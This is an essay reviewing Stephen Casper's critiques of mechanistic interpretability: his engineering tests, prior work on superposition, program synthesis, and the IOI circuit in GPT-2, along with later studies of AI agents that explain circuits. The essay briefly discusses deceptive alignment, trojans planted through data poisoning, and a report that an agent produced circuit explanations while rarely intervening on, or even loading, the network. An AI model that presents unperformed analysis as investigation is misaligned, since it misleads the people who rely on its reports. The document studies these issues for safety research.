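# Stephen Casper's critiques of mechanistic interpretability in AI safety research

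## The research Casper criticised and the standard he applied

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a trained neural network by working out what its internal parts compute. Many of them worry about the safety of advanced AI, including Stephen Casper, who wrote one of the longest criticisms of the field. In February 2023 Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, began publishing *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, twelve posts that argue for treating the subject as engineering. In the opening post, *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I*, scasper (2023) claimed that interpretability research, inside AI safety and outside it, was "not very productive" and might stay that way, though he granted that this claim was deliberately provocative. He cited a dataset of 5,199 papers but saw very few tools that helped anyone with a real system.

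In the fifth and sixth posts, Casper directs this complaint at the AI safety interpretability community, which he abbreviates as TAISIC. The community consists of researchers at a handful of organisations who study network internals for the sake of AI safety.

### Neurons, attention heads and circuits

A neural network does arithmetic in layers. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight and adds up the results. In a common design, it outputs the sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. This output is called the neuron's activation. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations vary with the input.

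Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, also contain attention heads. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, a head scores that token and the ones before it, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and brings in information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. This lets the processing of a word late in a sentence depend on a word near the start.

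Training adjusts a model's weights, sometimes billions of them, until the outputs are good. Nobody writes the weights by hand, and no labels explain what they do. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, compares the process to growing a plant, since developers set the conditions but can't predict the exact structure that emerges.

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections said to carry out a particular task. The best-known account of the idea is *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which proposes that networks are made of features, each responding to a nameable property of the input, such as a curve or a floppy ear. A feature may be a single neuron or a combination of several. The weights between features form circuits, and the paper claims that a patient researcher can read algorithms from them. It also suggests that different networks develop similar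 features and circuits, though Olah and colleagues said they had only anecdotal evidence for this.

Circuits research has two steps, both illustrated by the curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier. The researcher first proposes a mechanistic hypothesis, a step-by-step account, close to a small program, of how the network produces a behaviour. Olah and colleagues proposed that each curve neuron combines the outputs of cruder curve detectors in an earlier layer. Detectors tuned to a similar angle excite it at every point along the curve, and detectors tuned to the opposite angle inhibit it. The strong positive weights lie in the shape of a curve, which fits this account.

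The team then tested the curve neurons by feeding the network artificial curves at many angles. They also rotated photographs that excited one curve neuron and watched its activation fade as the neuron for the next angle became active. They set weights by hand according to their hypothesis, and the handmade detectors behaved much like the originals.

Another common test is ablation, removing or overwriting an internal part to see how the network's behaviour changes. If the hypothesis is that five attention heads produce a behaviour, ablating those five should damage it, and ablating others should damage it much less. In causal scrubbing, the researcher instead replaces activations wherever the hypothesis implies that the replacement shouldn't matter, then measures how much of the behaviour survives. In *EIS V*, Casper called causal scrubbing an exciting approach to testing hypotheses, but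 he thought proposing them was the hard step.

A recurring obstacle in this literature is that some neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues attribute this to superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. Such neurons make circuits much harder to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible relationships, and the researcher can't consider them one at a time.

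### The papers Casper had in view

Casper criticised a line of work, most of which was published in the online journal Distill or inspired by it. It starts with *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Chris Olah and colleagues, which showed how to generate a picture of what activates a neuron by starting from random noise and gradually adjusting the image to raise the neuron's activation. *Zoom In* then set out a programme for studying circuits. In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues examined how the curve neurons respond to different angles and radii, and in *Curve Circuits* (2021) they recovered the detection algorithm from the weights.

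The later papers on Casper's list are about transformers. Elhage and colleagues (2021) analysed small ones and described induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that whatever followed it will come next. Olsson and colleagues (2022) studied induction heads in larger models and connected them with in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from the text it is given. Elhage and colleagues (2022) changed the network itself, making neurons in the same layer compete so that each might be easier to interpret. Wang and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, picks the right name to complete a certain kind of sentence. Nanda and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer trained to do modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock.

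None of these tasks is dangerous, but researchers hoped that this kind of work would eventually help make AI safer. Developers mostly evaluate a model by running it on test cases, and a model can pass these despite having a fault that they never trigger. Safety researchers worried most about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing but would act against its developers' wishes in other circumstances. A researcher who could read the model's internal computations might detect this without first finding those circumstances. Some also hoped for verification, meaning a well-founded argument, based on the model's mechanism, that it will always or never do a certain thing.

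Casper shared much of this hope. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, he said that interpretability is one of a few approaches that could characterise dangerous behaviour on highly unusual inputs. He criticised how researchers pursued interpretability and how they judged their progress.

### Alice, Bob and the three tests

*EIS II*, the second post, explains his standard with a parable based on a real incident from 2015, when Google's image software labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas. In it, two researchers try to fix the fault. Alice, a highly skilled mechanistic interpretability researcher, finds neurons and weights that seem to process human and gorilla faces, and publishes a detailed hypothesis supported by five kinds of evidence. When another researcher edits the model as her hypothesis suggests, the model starts classifying many gorillas as humans.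 Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, looks at the training data and notices how few Black people are in it. He suggests retraining on a more representative set, which mostly fixes the problem without side effects.

Casper argued that different methods should be judged by the same standard. If the goal is a classifier that works, Alice's method gets no credit for being difficult or for looking inside the network. He even said that an engineer has no special need for the word "interpretability", because anything that helps people describe, evaluate or repair a model serves the same purpose.

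An invented story can't show how often Alice would lose, because its author chose the ending. In reality neither of them won, since Google's remedy, at least as of 2018, was to stop the software from labelling anything as a gorilla, as one reader pointed out under the post. The setting also favours Bob. Users had already found the fault, and its cause was visible in the data, whereas deceptive alignment is frightening because nobody would have noticed anything yet. Casper anticipated this objection and replied that AI can do immense harm in many ways that involve no deception, and that mechanistic methods aren't the only ones suited to dealing with deception. He also conceded that some problems may need highly involved approaches.

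Another reader disputed the lesson about grading by pointing to early electric cars, which were worse than petrol cars in every respect except their theoretical promise. People judged them by a separate standard, which in hindsight looks wise. The analogy seems fair, but it only supports being patient with a young technology. It doesn't settle how long to be patient or what would count as a sign of progress.

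Casper illustrated what he would count as progress by describing an imaginary researcher who visualises a neuron and thinks the picture looks like dogs. At this stage the researcher has only a hypothesis. Next, the researcher finds that the neuron responds more to photographs of dogs than to other photographs. Casper still considered this too weak, because a neuron that correlates with dogs could be doing something much more complicated. The researcher then ablates the neuron, and the network can no longer classify dogs, even in kinds of pictures that were absent from its training data, but does everything else as well as before. This result satisfied Casper that the interpretation was useful.

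From this he drew three tests. An interpretability tool should help people, or automated processes, do at least one of the following:

- Predict how a system will behave on new and unusual inputs. Finding a trojan, a hidden behaviour planted in a network that appears only when a particular trigger is present, would count.
- Control the system through guided edits, for instance by removing a trojan while leaving everything else intact.
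- Replace a network that performs some nontrivial task with a simpler reverse-engineered program.

He thought the list was complete because one can only work with a system's inputs, work on the system itself, or get rid of it. He also wanted shared benchmarks built on such tasks, so that authors could no longer each pick the measure that made their own method look best.

Olah and colleagues had considered benchmarks in 2020 and proposed a different model, natural science. They viewed a network as something like an organism and thought claims about it should be falsifiable. They also said that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change, which is close to Casper's test of control. But a correct account of a dozen curve neurons fully meets their standard, while by Casper's it counts for little unless it helps with a problem that somebody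 has, and helps more than the alternatives do. Bob's remedy does well by Casper's standard, although it explains nothing about the inside of the network.

### What each side held

Casper called the research valuable and said it had been foundational to his own thinking. He wanted exploratory work on small models to continue, but he told Filan that most interpretability research in AI safety went into basic understanding, and he wanted to bring the field closer to an even balance between that and applications. He gave two further reasons for favouring applications. Powerful systems might arrive soon, in which case the tools would have to be ready. It is also hard to tell whether exploratory findings are useful until someone applies them, so researchers who only explore get poor feedback on their progress.

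Practitioners replied that understanding small mechanisms comes first and proves useful later. Olah and colleagues conceded that a claim about one circuit is much narrower than a claim about a whole model. They accepted this for the sake of rigour, and hoped that with enough effort researchers could break down statements about a model's behaviour into statements about circuits. Their favourite precedent was the microscope, which they said languished for around fifty years before Robert Hooke published drawings of what he had seen through one, including the first picture of a cell.

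Commenters made a more specific version of the reply under Casper's opening post. Ryan Greenblatt, who worked at the safety organisation Redwood Research, suggested that the lack of useful tools could be justified if there was a clear plan that depended on components nobody had built yet. Casper found this plausible but said he knew of no example. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher and the lead author of the modular addition paper, offered superposition as one. He wrote that researchers can't really grapple with circuits in language models until they understand superposition, and that this was why Anthropic's team was concentrating on it. This is a better argument than a general appeal to the history of science because outsiders can check a specific obstacle. Greenblatt thought a vaguer feeling that this sort of work has to help somehow was a very common motive in the field, and he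 was somewhat worried that it would lead people to allocate their effort badly.

When a commenter on *EIS V* wrote that solving toy problems has often led to theories that solve real ones, Casper agreed. But he said that toy work should at some point lead to competitive engineering, and that he saw no clear trend in that direction after six years of circuits research. Nanda has since moved somewhat closer to Casper's position. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he describes how his team gave up its ambitious reverse-engineering goals for work that it can check against measurable tasks on current models.

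Three of Casper's criticisms remain in dispute. He believed that safety researchers had overlooked earlier work, especially on getting computers to write programs, and that the known difficulties of that work limit how far circuits research can scale. He doubted that a circuit found on a narrow, hand-picked task explains the model that contains it. He also doubted that the research had been useful compared with simpler ways of finding and fixing the same faults.

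## Whether researchers overlooked earlier work, and whether their method can scale

Casper argued that safety researchers had cut themselves off from the rest of interpretability research. He cited *Toward Transparent AI*, a 2022 survey he co-wrote, which has 21 subsections on methods for studying the insides of neural networks. One is about circuits, and four draw significantly on work from the safety community. He had also heard people in that community advise newcomers to start on projects rather than read much of the literature. Some of them called other people's work "traditional interpretability", which he found somewhat pejorative.

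The count doesn't prove much. Casper and his co-authors decided how to divide the subsections, and a small group that concentrates on one approach would fill few of them however widely it read. The history in Saphra and Wiegreffe's *Mechanistic?* (2024) is better evidence. Chris Olah introduced the word "mechanistic" in 2020 to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier. His approach was new in computer vision, but when the circuits researchers turned to language models in 2021, others had already been studying neurons, attention and internal representations in those models for about five years. The established researchers published at language-processing conferences. Until mid-2023, the newcomers mostly posted on forums or met at invitation-only workshops, and many of the established researchers didn't know about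 them.

As a result, some earlier work didn't get credit. In his popular guide, Neel Nanda traced activation patching to a 2022 paper. In this technique, a researcher copies an activation from one run of a model into another to see what changes. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that two groups had already applied it to neural networks in 2020. They also collected public complaints from language researchers about methods that the mechanistic community had "reinvented" or "rediscovered". So others shared Casper's impression, though most of this evidence is also testimony from people who felt overlooked.

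### Old ideas under new names

Casper's longest example is superposition. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues were writing about "entangled" representations by 2012, and a research field called disentanglement developed to train networks whose separate units represent separate factors. In 2016 Arora and colleagues described words with several meanings as "polysemous" and their representations as being in "superposition". The Distill papers of 2017 and 2020 addressed much the same problem in neurons but, Casper thought, barely engaged with this work. He had a similar complaint about Elhage and colleagues' network of competing neurons, because AlexNet, a famous image classifier from 2012, already used a form of this competition.

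One reader replied that groups often work on the same idea under different names, and that anyone can find a paper's precursors in hindsight. This reader wrote that the criticism would be stronger if Casper could name an older paper that had already done what a newer one claimed as original. Another reader defended reinvention, arguing that nobody sees all the consequences of what they know, so restating an old idea can bring out something new. Casper accepted that this sometimes happens but saw no reason to think it had happened here. He said that the two vocabularies had confused and limited him personally, and that disentanglement research had produced valuable methods for training clearer networks while the safety community had not. He established that the ideas overlap, but it remains unclear how much work anyone repeated as a result.

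Casper called his objection to "contrast consistent search" a nitpick. Burns and colleagues introduced this method in 2022 to predict from a model's activations when it would say something dishonest. Casper pointed out that it is a kind of probing, which means training a simple classifier on activations to detect some concept. He also disputed the label "unsupervised", because the method needs paired true and false statements. He seems to have been right about both. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues treat the method as a probe and note that researchers still have to construct datasets with clear positive and negative cases.

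A reader pointed out an example Casper had missed, that causal scrubbing resembles earlier work by Geiger, Icard and Potts on causal abstraction. In that theory, a simple model faithfully describes a network if the causal effects of the model's parts summarise those of the network's parts. One of causal scrubbing's developers replied that the team had known this work well and considered their own importantly different, but had forgotten to cite it in their forum post. The omission therefore looks more like careless citation than ignorance.

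Casper also argued that detecting deceptive alignment is almost the same technical problem as detecting a trojan, because both stay hidden until some unusual condition triggers them. The main difference is that researchers plant trojans on purpose, typically by poisoning the training data. He didn't consider this a major blind spot, because many safety researchers already understood the connection. A commenter called the comparison a big stretch, arguing that whether something counts as deception depends on the reasoning behind it, and that a deceptive model needn't behave very differently from an honest one. That seems right as a point about definitions. Trojans are still useful for testing tools, because researchers can check whether a tool finds what they know is hidden. Success would show that the tool can find a behaviour with a definite trigger, which is only part of the problem.

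Mechanistic interpretability researchers have since become less isolated. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* has 29 authors from AI companies, universities and safety organisations, including Casper, Nanda and Geiger. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that language-processing researchers increasingly call their own work mechanistic, partly because the label attracts students and funding. They also found that mechanistic researchers had begun to publish at general machine learning conferences, though rarely at language-processing ones.

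### Why Casper expected hand-made explanations not to scale

The charge of overlooking earlier work matters most when that work contains a warning. Casper thought this was true of program synthesis, which means automatically producing programs that meet a specification or reproduce given behaviour.

Casper's argument is about proposing a mechanistic hypothesis, the step of circuits research that he considered harder than testing one. Such a hypothesis is in effect a program. Working it out from the network's inputs and outputs is program synthesis, while working it out from the weights and connections is much like translating between programming languages.

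Program synthesis and translation between programming languages had both long resisted automation. Casper cited a 2017 textbook on how badly synthesis scales, a 1999 work on the many hand-coded rules needed to translate between common programming languages, and a 2020 paper in which language models had limited success at such translation. He expected translating a neural network's weights to be harder still, because people can't read them the way they can read the source and target in those cases.

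Casper argued that circuits researchers had succeeded because they picked tasks for which anyone could write the program. For example, a machine with only two states could do what an induction head does. But people use neural networks precisely for tasks they can't write programs for, so he expected dangerous failures in advanced systems to have complicated mechanisms. In his view, explaining toy networks by hand would do no more to explain such failures than writing small programs by hand does to automate programming. He concluded that automating the generation of hypotheses was the only mechanistic work the community should prioritise.

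Casper thought researchers outside the safety community had made a start. They had extracted decision trees from networks and distilled networks into programs written in specialised languages. He wrote that some of this work seemed to be ahead of the safety community on that community's goals, but admitted that this work hadn't scaled either.

A commenter found the link to program synthesis possible but "far from obvious", and thought that a deep understanding of small mechanisms could prove useful in ways that are hard to predict. Casper called this plausible but a little hand-wavy. Another reader noted that almost any explanation could count as a program, including the equations astronomers use to predict how stars move. I think this objection deserved more weight than it got. People found those equations by hand, so the general difficulty of program synthesis doesn't show that people will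 fail to find a particular explanation. Casper could still reply that a large network may contain many unrelated mechanisms and no short law that covers them.

The modular addition network is a problem for the step about obvious programs. Anyone can write a program that adds numbers on a clock face, but the network had learned a different method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal down into waves. Sharkey and colleagues use it as an example of a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect. So a network can solve an easy task with a mechanism that nobody would guess, and in this case people found it without automation. However, the network had only one layer, and the work took experts a lot of effort.

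Casper also called for more automation than his argument requires. Under the sixth post, a commenter suggested that people and algorithms could generate hypotheses together, as long as the amount of human work grows very slowly with the size of the network. If it grew with the logarithm of the number of weights, a network with a billion weights would take only 1.5 times as much human work as one with a million. This is a better target than full automation because it only requires human effort to stay manageable. Neither side had shown that any method came close to meeting it.

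In their review, Sharkey and colleagues agree with Casper that interpretability needs scalable methods, but they add a step that his two leave out. Before anyone can describe a network's parts and test the descriptions, someone has to decide what the parts are, which they consider a central unsolved problem. Neurons and attention heads are poor candidates because many of them do several unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues also report that an algorithm called ACDC can find which components matter for a chosen task, but it doesn't explain what those components do. They conclude that fully automating the current procedure wouldn't give satisfactory explanations.

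### What AI agents could do by late 2026

All of Casper's evidence on program synthesis predates the current generation of language models. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) gave models a description of each of several simple video games, along with its source code, and asked them to write programs that play it. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, mostly failed to write good ones. By July 2026, its successor Opus 5 had written a program for Breakout, in which a paddle keeps a ball in play, that scored 580, compared with 550 for the best neural network in the team's own Breakout runs.

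OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had written that network's weights directly, without training. The team then tried the translation that Casper had expected to be hard, asking two AI agents, Astra itself and Claude Opus 5.5, to turn one of Astra's Breakout networks into equivalent Python code. The team let the agents analyse the weights but told them not to run the network. Within about six minutes, each had produced a program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Both worked out that two units track the ball's direction, that four predict where it will land, and that the network ignores the bricks.

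This is a real case of automatic translation from weights to a program, but the network was unusually easy to translate. Astra had first designed a strategy and then encoded it using only 815 of the 20,486 available weights, whereas ordinary training sets nearly all of them. When the team asked Astra to write networks that recognise handwritten digits, a task with no obvious program, they averaged about 50% accuracy, against 97% for a trained network. These results support Casper's distinction between tasks with and without an easy program.

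The agents had more trouble with trained networks. Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games of their own and showed Astra the weights. Astra reliably worked out where things were on the board, which a person can also see in a simple heatmap of the first layer, but it mostly missed how the games worked. For instance, it recognised Whac-A-Mole every time but thought the player collected moles by stepping on them. In another test, the team trained small language models to produce gibberish whenever a certain word appeared. Astra picked out the model poisoned throughout training in all ten runs, but it never found the trigger word or described what the model would do. In both tests it had to read the weights without running any code, whereas the agents that translated the Breakout network could use Python. The results therefore don't show how well an agent with proper tools would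 do on a trained network.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) did provide tools. Its agent examines one component of a circuit at a time, proposes what the component does, writes code to intervene on it, and revises the proposal if the result contradicts it. The researchers tested the agent on 84 small transformers with known mechanisms. Using whichever underlying model scored best on each measure, the agent assigned 79% of components to the right one of five roles and correctly described 83% of the tasks. Its detailed descriptions of components scored lower, averaging at most 0.59 on a scale from zero to one.

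Khan and colleagues conclude that testing is the main obstacle, the reverse of what Casper expected. In a sample of 17 components, the hypotheses from the three strongest models nearly always followed from what the agent had observed. The tests failed more often. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote code that ran 93% of the time but planned weaker tests. But a hypothesis can follow from the observations and still be wrong, and the modest scores for descriptions suggest that many were wrong or incomplete. Removing the testing stage lowered those scores by at most 0.07. It is therefore too early to say that generating hypotheses is now easier than testing them.

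The benchmark also favours the agents in the way Casper complained about. Its circuits come from short human-written programs and average fewer than two components. Khan and colleagues partly addressed this objection by testing a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, a language model trained in the usual way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight of the circuit's ten components correctly and the other two partly. Gemini 3.1 Pro got seven wrong, often because it mistook a signal that accompanied the answer for one that caused it. However, adding three numbers is still a task with an obvious program, and in every case the researchers had already located the circuit for the agent.

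Agents can also appear to explain a circuit without investigating it. When Khan and colleagues gave the general coding agent Claude Code 31 of the tasks without their prescribed procedure, it described as many tasks correctly as their own agent did. But it intervened on the network in only 15 cases, and in four it never loaded the network. The published explanation of a famous circuit may also be in a model's training data. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built their own agent and found, in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, that comparing its answers with published explanations can give it credit for remembering them. Khan and colleagues left the well-known indirect object circuit out of their benchmark for this reason.

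Other systems automate more of the work. The agent in Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) both chooses which features to study and explains them. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a team of agents that takes a topic from a person, forms hypotheses, runs experiments with a library of 32 interpretability methods and checks the results. Researchers have built the kind of automation Casper asked for, but they have not yet shown that it can explain a complicated behaviour whose mechanism nobody knew beforehand.

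Researchers may also be able to do without explicit programs. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes training an AI assistant on a task that requires knowledge of another network's internals, such as predicting its behaviour from its activations. One such assistant compresses the activations into a short list of concepts and answers questions using only that list. If this works, Casper was wrong that automated hypothesis generation is the only hope for scaling. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez worries that a system trained for accurate prediction may give explanations that sound right but don't help an expert catch mistakes. He proposes keeping explicit hypotheses and testing them by intervening on the model. His paper is a research plan, so it doesn't yet show which approach works better.

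### Networks designed to be easier to understand

Casper also suggested making the networks themselves easier to translate. Intrinsic interpretability means building or training a network so that people can understand it more easily, while post hoc methods analyse a network after ordinary training. The two combine well because they apply at different stages. He found it odd that the safety community worked almost entirely on post hoc methods, and guessed that this was partly because of who happened to have founded the field. He added that, without shared benchmarks, researchers also had little incentive to try new combinations of existing methods.

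By 2025 this suggestion had become fairly mainstream. Sharkey and colleagues list several ways to follow it, including forcing activations into a discrete code, letting only a few neurons be active at once, and removing most of the connections between them. They also explain why it hadn't become standard. Many networks trained for clearer activations performed worse than ordinary ones, and superposition often reappeared. Training a large model from scratch is also expensive, so they suggest adjusting existing models to make them more interpretable.

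*Weights to Code* (2026) combines this idea with program extraction, using a transformer designed to work in discrete steps. In one set of tests, a single layer with two attention heads and one small block of neurons was enough for three simple tasks, one of which involved the sum of the last two inputs. The method recovered a valid program of 22 to 31 lines in all three training runs on every task. With one head, it failed on one of the tasks every time, and with no heads it failed on all of them, probably because networks that small couldn't do the tasks in the first place. The extractions are impressive, but a programmer could have written any of the three programs by hand.

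## Whether an explanation of a narrow task explains the model

In his sixth post, Casper accused interpretability researchers of cherry-picking, both by showing only their clearest examples and by choosing tasks because they would give clean results.

### Selected pictures and easy tasks

The cover of *Feature Visualization* shows generated pictures of what activates certain neurons, and most of them are easy to describe. Casper compared them with typical generated pictures from a deep layer of another image classifier, which were much harder to make out. He admitted that he also put his best examples at the front of his papers because they help readers understand the idea, but he objected when a paper relied entirely on chosen examples. A large network has so many neurons and weights that a researcher who keeps looking will find some that fit a hypothesis, and Olah and colleagues did not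 correct for how many they had looked through.

Olah's team had presented a neuron that seemed to respond to cats, foxes and cars, supporting this with the photographs that activated it most. Casper asked why researchers shouldn't just use such photographs instead of generated pictures. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues had compared the two in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) by asking people to pick which of two new images would strongly activate part of a network. People got 92% right after seeing photographs and 82% after seeing generated pictures, compared with 50% for guessing. A commenter replied that a generated picture can show which detail of the photographs a neuron responds to. Casper agreed that generated pictures add something to the photographs, but he still wanted researchers to prove their usefulness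 on a task.

He also thought the tasks were too easy. The curve circuits build curves out of edges, as anyone would expect. Work on induction heads studied them directly in small models but relied mostly on correlations in large ones. Casper conceded that the accounts of curve detection and modular addition left little room for doubt, but he objected that success on such tasks is little evidence of success on harder ones. He added that the researchers hadn't explained how they chose their tasks, so readers couldn't tell how many less convenient ones they had passed over.

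That last charge isn't quite fair to the best-known paper on his list, *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). Wang, Variengien and colleagues did select their task partly because it "admits an interpretable algorithm", but they said so in the paper. They also called this sort of work "streetlight interpretability", after the habit of searching where the light is good, and said the task was probably unrepresentative.

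### How GPT-2 small picks a name

The task is indirect object identification (IOI). GPT-2 small should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues proposed that it does this in three steps:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

They attributed these steps to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven classes. At the second "John", duplicate token heads detect that the name has occurred before. Induction heads do the same by another route, with help from previous token heads. S-inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it leads the name mover heads to copy Mary rather than John. Negative name mover heads work against the right answer, perhaps as a hedge. Backup name mover heads take over only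 when researchers knock out the ordinary name movers. The team discovered them by accident, when they knocked out all the name movers and performance fell by only 5%.

Wang and colleagues measured performance by the margin between the model's scores for the right name and the wrong one, which averaged 3.56 in the full model. They then set three tests for the circuit:

- Faithfulness means that the circuit performs about as well as the whole model. The team overwrote every head outside the circuit with its average activation on similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The circuit kept 87% of the margin.
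- Completeness means that the circuit contains everything the model uses. If so, knocking out the same heads should harm the circuit and the model equally. This held for random sets of heads and for whole classes, but a deliberate search found sets for which the two margins differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original margin.
- Minimality means that the circuit contains nothing superfluous. For every head, the team found a situation in which removing it changed the margin by at least 1% of its original size.

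Faithfulness was a weak test on its own. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the model's margin, although random knockouts easily showed that it was incomplete. The team admitted that they didn't know why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, or what the blocks of neurons between the attention layers contribute. Those blocks matter, because the model couldn't do the task when the team removed all but the first.

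The explanation made a successful prediction. If the model picks the name that isn't repeated, repeating both names should cause errors. When the team added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Mentioning John again had no such effect. This is a modest success on Casper's test of predicting behaviour on unusual inputs, though the researchers said someone could have found these sentences without the circuit. The result also exposed a gap in the explanation, since the model still got 77% of the sentences right even though the three steps no longer determined an answer.

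### Charlie's roller skates

In Casper's counterexample, Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates. The text ends with "So Bob gave a gift of roller skates to". Bob and Charlie each appear twice, so removing repeated names leaves Alice. But the right answer is Charlie, and Casper checked that GPT-2 small gives it.

One sentence is enough to show that the three steps don't describe the model's general ability to identify indirect objects. It doesn't show that the circuit is wrong about the sentences Wang and colleagues studied, or that the model uses different heads for Charlie. It also doesn't show how the model got the answer. The method could have been as crude as favouring a name near "roller skates".

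Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran a more systematic test. They kept the two characters but added sentences so that the recipient's name appeared two or three times. The full model's margin fell from 3.48 to 2.12 with two mentions and 1.23 with three. The circuit's margin hardly changed, and with three mentions it was 2.6 times the model's. A circuit that does much better than the model isn't a faithful account of it. And if this circuit worked by the three-step algorithm, it should have failed completely on these prompts.

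Researchers test a circuit by overwriting everything outside it, and the team traced the odd result to this method. In this circuit, the only route into the duplicate token heads starts at the second mention of the giver, so the recipient's repetition never reaches those heads. As a result, the circuit always rules out the giver, which happens to be correct. In the intact model, several heads divide their attention between the two repeated names.

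When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits that fit the longer prompts, they found the same 26 heads each time, with 10 or 20 connections added to the original 110. They concluded that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. The list of heads does generalise well, which is a success for the original work, but the algorithm does not. The new circuits don't explain how the model chooses between two repeated names, although the order of the names plays some part. Neither variant has a third character, so the experiment doesn't show what happens with Charlie.

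### Subnetworks that work only in isolation

Casper took a deeper worry about circuits from *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2020). Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues left the random weights of neural networks unchanged and only deleted connections, keeping those that helped with image classification. The remaining subnetworks classified images well. If pruning can produce a working classifier from random weights, then finding a subnetwork that does a task isn't evidence that the original network did the task that way. Casper suggested that the IOI circuit might be partly "frivolous" in this sense.

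In the comments on *EIS V*, someone asked why such a subnetwork shouldn't generalise. Casper replied that it might, but that a subnetwork can do something in isolation that it doesn't do as part of the full network, and that pruning for performance is a way of training a network rather than interpreting one.

This clarified version is more convincing, and the results on repeated names support it, because there the isolated circuit solved the task in a way that the full model doesn't. But Wang and colleagues traced effects backwards through the working model rather than simply pruning for performance, and they separately checked that the name mover heads copy names. Those heads do so over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The worry about frivolous subnetworks therefore applies much more to the isolated circuit's scores than to the roles of its main heads.

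### Whether a task has only one circuit

A related problem is that several circuits may explain the same behaviour equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) shows this in networks small enough for researchers to list every candidate explanation. More than one circuit reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and one circuit could have several valid interpretations.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found something similar in GPT-2. They searched for one subnetwork that could do IOI, then for another, with a penalty for reusing connections. The two subnetworks had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Both chose the right name every time. Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit is one valid account among many, and that the model normally runs several such mechanisms at once.

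The second conclusion needs more support. The search selected connections for performance, so Casper's worry about pruning applies to it. When the team removed either subnetwork, the rest of the model scored about 46%, no better than guessing, although more than 90% of the other subnetwork remained. If the two were independent mechanisms, the model should have scored higher.

Circuits that look different may also do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five language models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits differed in structure, but in every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. That result is reassuring, but the circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) were not interchangeable.

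The explanation also depends on the method used to find it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), two variants of the same automatic technique produced IOI circuits that overlapped by only 7%. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that two common ways of ablating neurons disagreed completely about the same neurons. It also found that alternative circuits are common when a model is unsure of its answer and rarer when it is confident. If models tend to be less sure when they are wrong, competing explanations will be most common for the mistakes that safety researchers most want to understand. Average scores can hide a circuit's failure to explain these mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), the model got only 640 of 60,000 IOI prompts wrong, so a circuit could reproduce none of those errors and still match the model's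 answers almost 99% of the time.

Even the original IOI sentences may involve more than one mechanism. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), Franco, Rohr and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each prompt. In GPT-2 small, these circuits fell into two groups, depending on whether the recipient's name came first or second. Both groups used the same name mover head, but it received different signals. When the recipient came second, earlier heads marked that name as something like "second item in a parallel pair", which isn't a step in the published algorithm. When the recipient came first, the signals were vaguer cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive rather than conclusive.

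In a different model, Pythia-160M, the circuits varied with the wording instead. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) also reports that different sentence templates trigger different circuits, and suggests that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of templates is unlimited. Casper's objection to IOI has therefore become stronger since 2023. Researchers keep finding the heads that Wang and colleagues identified, but the short algorithm now looks like a summary of several processes that give the same answer on simple sentences.

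### Two tasks that the solvers didn't choose

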